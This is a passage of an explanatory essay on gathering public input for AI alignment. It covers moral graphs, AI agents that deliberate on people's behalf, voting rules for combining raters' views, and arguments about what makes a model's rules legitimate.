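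A chatbot based on GPT-4 asked participants what an assistant should consider when replying to requests, including one from a girl deciding whether to have an abortion. If someone answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to. It then summarised their answers on a "values card". Some participants wanted the assistant to help the girl find someone with more life experience to talk to, while others wanted it to help her decide without pushing any agenda.

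Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

To choose the winning values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages. If some people judge A wiser than B and others judge D wiser than A, D also gets credit for A's win over B. One value on the abortion question came from a woman who had considered an abortion. It rose to the top under PageRank as more people took part, but slipped slightly when they counted only direct votes.

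About 89% of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't won. Seven in ten said they had learned something about other people's values. These figures are high for a process that typically took 15 minutes.

The stories are the weakest part of the method. The researchers had GPT-4 present each change as a plausible gain in wisdom, which made the question leading, and they acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result. They also found that people were as likely to choose cards written for other requests (38.3%) as cards written for their own (38.2%). They take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards were too general to give much guidance in any situation.

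Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph for future work. They demonstrated a simpler use, in which GPT-4 looked up a suitable values card at each point in a conversation and followed it.

### AI agents that deliberate for people

Deliberation takes time that most people don't have, so *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do it for them. An agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Another model drafts the group's policy and revises it after each round.

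The main study, published in November 2026, recruited 746 participants to match the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Participants divided a budget among four priorities on a topic such as AI and privacy. Each person tried three processes in random order: joining a discussion with four AI agents that played other people, having an agent represent them, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone.

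Participants rated their satisfaction on a ten-point scale at 7.6 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for the agents and 6.1 for the single AI. The researchers report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness, but the 68% matches only one of their three measures of satisfaction. The table shows each improvement over the single AI in standard deviations.

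| Measure | Agents | Taking part | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Direct comparison of the three | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Perceived fairness | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

Agents were still better than the single AI on every measure, and their fairness ratings weren't significantly lower than those for taking part. But nobody in the study deliberated with another person. The researchers asked whether people would prefer agents or a discussion with other humans, and opinions split evenly.

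In a separate experiment with 5,947 discussions, Anthis and colleagues had agents represent simulated people and varied the agents' instructions. They measured influence by how similar the final budget was to the one that the simulated person wanted:

similarity = 100 − half the total difference across the four priorities

If someone wants to spend 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the group decides on 25% each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

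Agents had more influence when they were told to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Stating exact figures also helped, and honest figures helped more than exaggerated ones. Agents who spoke later had more influence, as did those based on Claude Opus 5. Those based on Mistral Large had the least. Whether agents relied on logic or on personal stories made no significant difference.

People who know this can gain influence by telling their agents to be long-winded and stubborn, much as raters can gain influence by exaggerating their preferences. If everyone did this, the advantage would presumably disappear, but the discussions would probably get worse. Four in five participants said they were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent speaks, but haven't tested this. A limit on message length seems just as necessary.

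### Does deliberation produce considered judgments?

Supporters of deliberation hope it turns first reactions into considered judgments. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that this takes human engagement and that speeding it up would lose much of the benefit. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, likewise argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in deliberation.

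In the agent study, people's own preferred budgets shifted by 15.4 percentage points on average when they took part and by 13.9 when an agent represented them. Most of the change therefore happened even when people did not join the discussion. However, the study had no group that only answered the same question twice, so some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency. To show that the new views were carefully considered, researchers would have to ask again weeks later, in different words.

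Agreement is also poor evidence of reflection, because people may agree out of politeness or fatigue, or because the wording is vague. Anthis and colleagues first had agents write policies in ordinary prose, and all 1,000 discussions ended in agreement at the earliest possible round. They switched to budgets because giving more to one priority means giving less to another, which made the disagreements visible. The study used agents rather than people, but human groups can also agree on a sentence that each member reads differently.

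In live groups, people with higher status often speak more. Written rounds under aliases, with one message per person, reduce this advantage. They don't remove it, since longer messages and later turns still had more influence in the agent results.

Organisers can't avoid influencing the result. When Huang and colleagues ran pilots without example statements, participants were confused and made off-topic suggestions. The researchers then supplied 21 examples, which they think made little difference among 275 statements. OpenAI's influence was probably greater, because it chose all the requests and wrote the first six criteria for each.

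People who take part may also differ from those who don't. Anthropic's project excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, and OpenAI's required participants to read English. In the agent study, people who used AI more and viewed it more favourably were more satisfied with all three processes, so people who avoid AI might be less satisfied.

Deliberation takes time, which limits how many questions a group can consider. If participants typically spent 15 minutes each, the 500 people in the moral graph study spent about 125 hours on three requests. No group could deliberate at that rate about every comparison in a training dataset, so groups have to agree on general guidance, which an AI judge then applies to particular answers.

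Much of the original disagreement can return at that stage. Under Anthropic's public constitution, the AI judge has to choose the response that is "most friendly", and also the one that gives "clear and concise answers". Someone who likes warmth and someone who likes bluntness could each support both principles. But for the user panicking about a presentation, the first principle favours the warm answer and the second the blunt one. Huang and colleagues didn't ask participants how to resolve such conflicts and left the trade-offs to the model.

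They suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour while they choose principles. A developer could also bring the same people back to judge the trained model's answers and see whether they still accept the principles. OpenAI worked in the opposite direction, inferring rules from participants' judgements of particular answers. It would therefore need to ask participants whether they accept those rules, which it acknowledges it didn't do.

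## What would make the result legitimate

A decision procedure is legitimate if it gives people who disagree with its result a reason to accept it. Suppose OpenAI did show its participants the rules it had drawn from their answers, and 30% objected. The company could reply that the other 70% approved. Whether that gives the 30% a reason to accept the rules depends on how fairly OpenAI ran the exercise and on what right it had to decide the matter at all.

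*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses "legitimacy" in a second sense, common in sociology, in which power is legitimate if the people subject to it widely believe it is rightly exercised. A company needs that belief too, because people resist rules they think nobody had the right to make. But the belief can be mistaken, so evidence that people accept a procedure doesn't show that they have good reason to.

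### Accuracy, representativeness, popularity and trust

A legitimate procedure can give a wrong answer. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, imagine a public divided over whether a history of substance abuse should affect a patient's place on the waiting list for a donor organ. After a public debate and a referendum, people on the losing side may still think the rule is immoral, but they have a political reason to accept it. If a software company had guessed the same rule and built it into the hospitals' systems, patients would wait just as long, but the losing side would not have that political reason to accept the rule.

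A representative sample doesn't guarantee legitimacy either. A company could survey a perfect cross-section of the country and then adopt only the views it already shared. Conversely, people who lose in a fair court usually have reason to accept the ruling, even though judges aren't a cross-section of the public.

Social media shows that a popular system can still lack legitimacy. Abiri notes that the platforms gave people far more ways to speak and organise, but the public still questioned why a handful of companies should decide who gets heard.

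Trust is harder to separate from legitimacy, because legitimacy in Abiri's sense is close to trust. But people can trust a procedure for poor reasons. Abiri cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang in China, where legal form alone made policies seem more legitimate to respondents, even without independent courts and when the policy was online censorship. Signs of fair treatment, such as giving people a hearing, had a larger effect. A company might win trust by publishing an official-looking constitution that changes nothing about its model. People can also distrust a fair procedure, as when a losing candidate's supporters wrongly believe someone rigged the count.

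### The case for giving raters authority

Coyne sets out when raters might have authority over a model, rather than just supplying evidence or applying the company's views. The case for it comes down to four premises:

1. Widely used models shape many people's choices.
2. Influence of this kind must be justifiable to the people subject to it.
3. A fair procedure among representative people supplies that justification.
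4. Combining raters' feedback can be such a procedure.

Even if all four are true, something else, such as a law, might justify the model's behaviour equally well.

### Can't users just switch?

The first premise is much stronger for some uses of AI than for others. Someone who dislikes a warm answer about a presentation can ask for a blunt one or try another chatbot, so it would be odd to call the warm answer an exercise of power. But Abiri also means search engines and hiring systems, and cites the philosopher Seth Lazar's view that automated systems now strongly influence what people may know and what options they have.

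Being free to switch models helps users less when the alternatives are alike. Nearly all of the 21 language models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave secular answers, so a user who wanted religious comfort would have gained little by changing products. Switching also doesn't help people who aren't users. A job applicant can't choose which model an employer uses to screen applications.

Schuster and Kilov argue that using AI at scale can turn scattered bad luck into a systematic disadvantage. Suppose an applicant with a gap in their CV applies to ten employers, each with a 30% chance of rejecting them because of it. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is about six in a million. If they all use the same model, and it has a 30% chance of treating the gap as disqualifying, that chance rises to 30%. The average rejection rate is the same in both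 cases, so a company that checked only the average wouldn't notice the difference.

Abiri would require publicly made rules only for systems that meaningfully affect speech, opportunities or legal outcomes, with lighter requirements for other systems. The first premise is easy to defend within those limits, but much of what raters judge, such as tone and length, then falls outside the argument.

### Does a company owe the public a justification?

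Newspapers influence what people think, but hardly anyone believes that the public must approve their editorial line. Political philosophers disagree about whether private companies with enough influence have stronger duties. John Rawls's principles of justice apply to the "basic structure" of society, meaning its main institutions, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute over what this includes. Some philosophers count only institutions with legal power to coerce, which excludes private companies, while others go by how profoundly an institution affects people. If only coercive institutions count, the second premise fails for a chatbot company but could still hold for a welfare office using the same model.

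Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues in an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences that AI systems used in some contexts must meet a standard of public justification, with particular attention to the people who are worst off. That seems right for a model that screens job applicants, because applicants can't avoid being screened without giving up their chance at the job.

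But a company that owes people a justification doesn't necessarily owe them a vote. It could publish its reasons and answer objections instead. Schuster and Kilov ask only that people have some good reason to accept a result, which is a lower standard than requiring a reason nobody could reject. The second premise therefore supports giving explanations, and the case for rater authority depends mostly on the other two premises.

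### Would a representative panel be enough?

One objection to giving a representative panel authority is that its members answer to the company that recruited them. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies and even give them power to supervise the government. The comparison works only if the company gives up control. A government often has to change the law to abolish an agency, whereas a company can ignore its panel at any time unless it has bound itself not to.

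Abiri doubts that any body created by a company is enough. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about users' posts and publishes reasoned opinions, much like a court. Abiri accepts that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary, but they can justify only how Meta moderates speech, not why Meta should have so much power over it. A panel of raters would have the same limitation. Still, if no public institution has made a rule about how chatbots discuss abortion, the company has to decide somehow, and dissenters have a better reason to accept a fair panel's decision than one made by the company's staff.

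The panel also has to represent the right people. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from everyone the system will affect. A company could sample from that population, as organisers do for citizens' assemblies, or let people elect representatives. Small children and others who can't easily give feedback might need someone to speak for them. If a behaviour affects people who don't use the system, a panel made up only of users doesn't represent everyone it should.

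Even when a panel is representative, some losers have less reason than others to accept its decisions. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept majority rule when they can expect to be in the majority on other questions. Suppose a panel votes on 20 questions and splits 70–30 each time. If people's positions on different questions are unrelated, a typical member wins about 14 of the votes. If the same 30% lose every time, those members win none. The average member is on the winning side 70% of the time in both cases, so the company can't distinguish them unless it records who cast each vote.

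### Is a label a vote?

Ordinary RLHF is very different from a referendum. Schuster and Kilov point out that raters can't debate a policy before they help create it, because the policy emerges only as the model learns from their labels. Raters also don't know how any particular label will affect the result. For example, two people could each label a few hundred organ-transplant cases without finding out that the model had learned a rule about substance abuse.

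This comparison makes voting look better than it is. People who elect a parliament don't know which laws it will pass, or what effects those laws will have, but they can judge the results and vote again. Paid raters normally can't change their labels after seeing the results. A company could answer much of the objection by telling a panel how it would combine their labels, then showing them the trained model and letting them reject it. The panel would still see only a tiny sample of the model's behaviour.

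Schuster and Kilov also consider whether everyone affected might accept the procedure itself, perhaps for different reasons. They argue that the procedure fails this test if even one person has no good reason to accept it, for example because that person believes such decisions should come from democratic debate. This standard is very demanding, although they think the basic structure of a democratic society plausibly meets it.

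A more practical problem is that the company chooses how to count. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda count, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Under instant-runoff voting, C has the fewest first choices and drops out, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the method discards the narrowest win, A's over B, and B comes first.

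Each option therefore wins under a respectable rule. If a company picks the rule after seeing the rankings, it is also choosing the winner. It can avoid this by committing to a rule in advance, but it still has to defend the rule, its choice of questions, and the weight it gives each person.

Ordinary paid labelling therefore doesn't satisfy the fourth premise. A panel could satisfy it for a limited set of questions if its members knew what they were deciding and the rule was fixed beforehand.

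### Consent, expertise and company responsibility

Users' consent may be enough to justify many decisions, since people choose a chatbot, accept its terms and can often change its tone. But it can't justify what the model does to someone else, and people who accept the terms without knowing how the company trained the model have agreed to very little.

A company could instead make the decisions itself and take the blame for the wrong ones. People could then hold the company accountable, but that alone doesn't give them a reason to accept its view of abortion.

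A different reason to accept a model is that the experts it follows are probably right. People defer to surgeons and pilots for this reason, and a company can justify a model that follows pharmacists about doses in the same way. Schuster and Kilov argue that this doesn't extend to moral controversies because nobody can check the answers. Testers can discover that a face-recognition system identifies Barack Obama but not the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, because they know whose photographs they used. They have no comparable set of verified answers about abortion. An early medical-ethics system called MedEthEx learned from one professional ethicist and couldn't learn from two who disagreed, so people who trusted a different ethicist had little reason to follow it.

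### Fair treatment of competing claims

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that developers should look for fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than try to identify the true moral principles. He and Geoff Keeling developed this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. In the abstract of his talk on it, *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel argues that two common goals, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when several parties are involved and don't adequately address the need to justify a system to the people it affects. He proposes aligning AI with principles that come out of fair processes instead.

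This account handles third parties better than rating does. If a user asks for help writing a cruel message to a colleague, the colleague has a claim too, even though nobody asked them to rate the answer. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise treats alignment as balancing several parties' preferences and needs, and suggests that the right principles may vary with local customs and the kind of task.

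Much then depends on what counts as a fair process. One candidate is Rawls's veil of ignorance, under which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested it in five studies with 2,508 participants. People behind the veil more often chose principles for AI that gave priority to the worst-off, and more often endorsed their choice on reflection. Concern for fairness explained this better than politics or attitudes to risk.

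The veil of ignorance removes self-interest, so it is well suited to deciding who gets help first. It is less useful when people disagree for moral reasons. Someone who thinks abortion is wrong would probably still think so without knowing their own sex or income. Gabriel and Keeling's account therefore explains well what a company owes people, but the company would still need a voting rule or some other way to settle moral disagreements.

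### Public control

Abiri proposes that a public body, rather than the company, set the most important rules for a model, an approach he calls public constitutional AI. The body, which could be a legislature, an agency or a regulator overseeing an industry code, would adopt binding principles, publish its reasons and revise the principles through a public procedure. People whose preferred rules were not adopted could then accept the result for the same reasons they accept other laws, and they already have ways of trying to change it.

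But public control also has serious problems. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that majorities have historically endorsed discriminatory norms, and that a legitimate process can still produce bad ones. A government could also use a public constitution to censor. Abiri accepts that no single set of rules is likely to be recognized everywhere, and proposes shared rules with local additions. Repressive governments could easily exploit those additions, so a company would need some limits that no government could remove, and would have to justify them on other grounds.

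Consent seems enough to make the result legitimate for most questions of tone, and expertise for most questions of fact. When a model must treat everyone the same way on a contested moral question, public control has the strongest claim to legitimacy, as long as basic rights limit what a majority can demand.

### Who decides when principles conflict

Even if the principles are legitimate, someone has to decide how a model should apply them. For example, friendliness and conciseness can conflict under Anthropic's public constitution, and someone has to choose which takes priority.

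Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often this happens. They took 21 principles from Anthropic's public-constitution project and applied them to two sets of human comparisons, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and a safety dataset from Peking University. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged separately which answer fitted each principle better, or said that neither did. The researchers then sorted the pairs into three groups:

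- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favours each answer.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

Principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. Raters had to decide a larger share for themselves, because principles also give no guidance in cases of indifference.

Raters also contradicted the principles when there was a consensus among them, 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data. In the Peking University data, they did so 14.4% of the time when judging overall preference and 20.0% when judging helpfulness alone. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong. A consensus may rest on only one of the 21 principles, if the other 20 favor neither response, and a rater may have cared about something that none of them covered. GPT-4o may also have misapplied a principle, as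 the researchers acknowledge. Anthropic's raters often disagreed with its own researchers too, so frequent disagreement with any outside standard is unsurprising.

When principles conflicted in Anthropic's data, raters most often sided with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Free speech, obedience and helpfulness ranked near the bottom. Helpfulness probably ranked low because these comparisons were about harm. But the raters weren't working from this list of principles. The ordering emerged from thousands of separate choices, and nobody had decided that free speech should usually give way.

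Buyl and colleagues then checked whether models learned the same ordering. They measured the share of pairs of principles that a model ranked in the opposite order from the human raters. If the two orderings were unrelated, the share would be 50%. It was 14% and 21% for two reward models fine-tuned on Anthropic's data, and 71% and 44% for the language models trained against those reward models.

These last figures suggest that raters' priorities can get lost between the reward model and the language model, but the evidence is weak. The researchers asked the language models to judge pairs of answers and didn't examine the answers the models wrote themselves. The model that scored 71% had already scored 69% before training. It also contradicted the principles' consensus about two-thirds of the time, which is worse than guessing, so it may have been bad at the task.

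Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, adds that many of these judgments appear only in the answers a model gives once people are using it. An audit of a fixed set of older answers can miss them. Judges have a similar freedom when legal principles conflict, but they usually have to give reasons, and a higher court can overrule them. A model can repeat the same unexplained choice in millions of conversations before anyone reviews it.

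### What companies disclose, and who has the last word

OpenAI introduced its 2025 survey on the Model Spec by saying that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. But its own reviewers decided which of the resulting proposals to adopt, so the survey influenced the company without binding it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the company had earlier run pilot studies with around 1,000 people and wanted much broader input in future.

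The table compares that survey and Anthropic's 2023 experiment with the ordinary labelling behind current models.

| | OpenAI's survey | Anthropic's public constitution | Ordinary labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | 1,002 US adults | Contractors and users, in undisclosed proportions |
| Rule for combining answers | Published for scoring answers, but not for accepting changes to the Spec | Published | Not disclosed |
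| Who had the last word | OpenAI's reviewers | The researchers | The company |

Both companies have therefore shown that they can explain how they combine people's views, but they have done so for special projects, not for the paid comparisons they use routinely. Anthropic, for example, doesn't say in its September 2026 system card how it weights or combines its paid raters' choices.

Both companies also publish the principles they want their models to follow. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a public reference point that people can use to understand and criticise its approach. This benefits outsiders, who can compare a model's behaviour with a written standard, but it doesn't give them any power to change that standard. In both public-input projects, participants could advise the company but not overrule it.

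### Tests of a legitimate process

A company that claims public authority for its model should be able to show how it got from people's answers to the result. The welfare calculations of Wojtowicz and colleagues use explicit numbers for each person's weight and for any limit on how much a person may lose, and a company could publish those numbers. Pooling labels also weights raters, by their share of the labels, but the company may never have calculated those weights. A good test is whether an outsider could reproduce the result from the anonymised answers and the published rule. With the 23 rankings above, anyone could check that C won by a single point and that A would have won under instant-runoff voting. Where publishing individual answers might identify people, an independent auditor could do the check.

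The company should also record dissent by publishing how people split on each question and how often the same people lost. A panel's decisions are harder to defend if the same 30% lose on all 20 questions than if the minority keeps changing. For written principles, the company could publish how often each one gave way to another, as Buyl and colleagues did, using answers that its current model has given.

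To make public input binding, the company would say in advance which questions the panel decides and on what grounds the company may refuse to comply. Abiri would require whoever adopts the rules to respond to the public's proposals and either follow them or justify departing from them. Such a commitment is hard to fake over time. If the company has never adopted a decision that its own staff opposed, outsiders have little reason to believe that the panel has any authority.

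Finally, people need a way to contest the result. Abiri proposes public logs of rule changes, a right to petition for new ones, and impartial review with published deadlines. The reviewers can't be the team that wrote the rule, and people who have never used the model must be able to apply. One warm answer about a presentation doesn't need an appeal, but a job applicant whom a model has wrongly rejected needs someone who can reverse the decision and, if the rule was at fault, change it for the next applicant.
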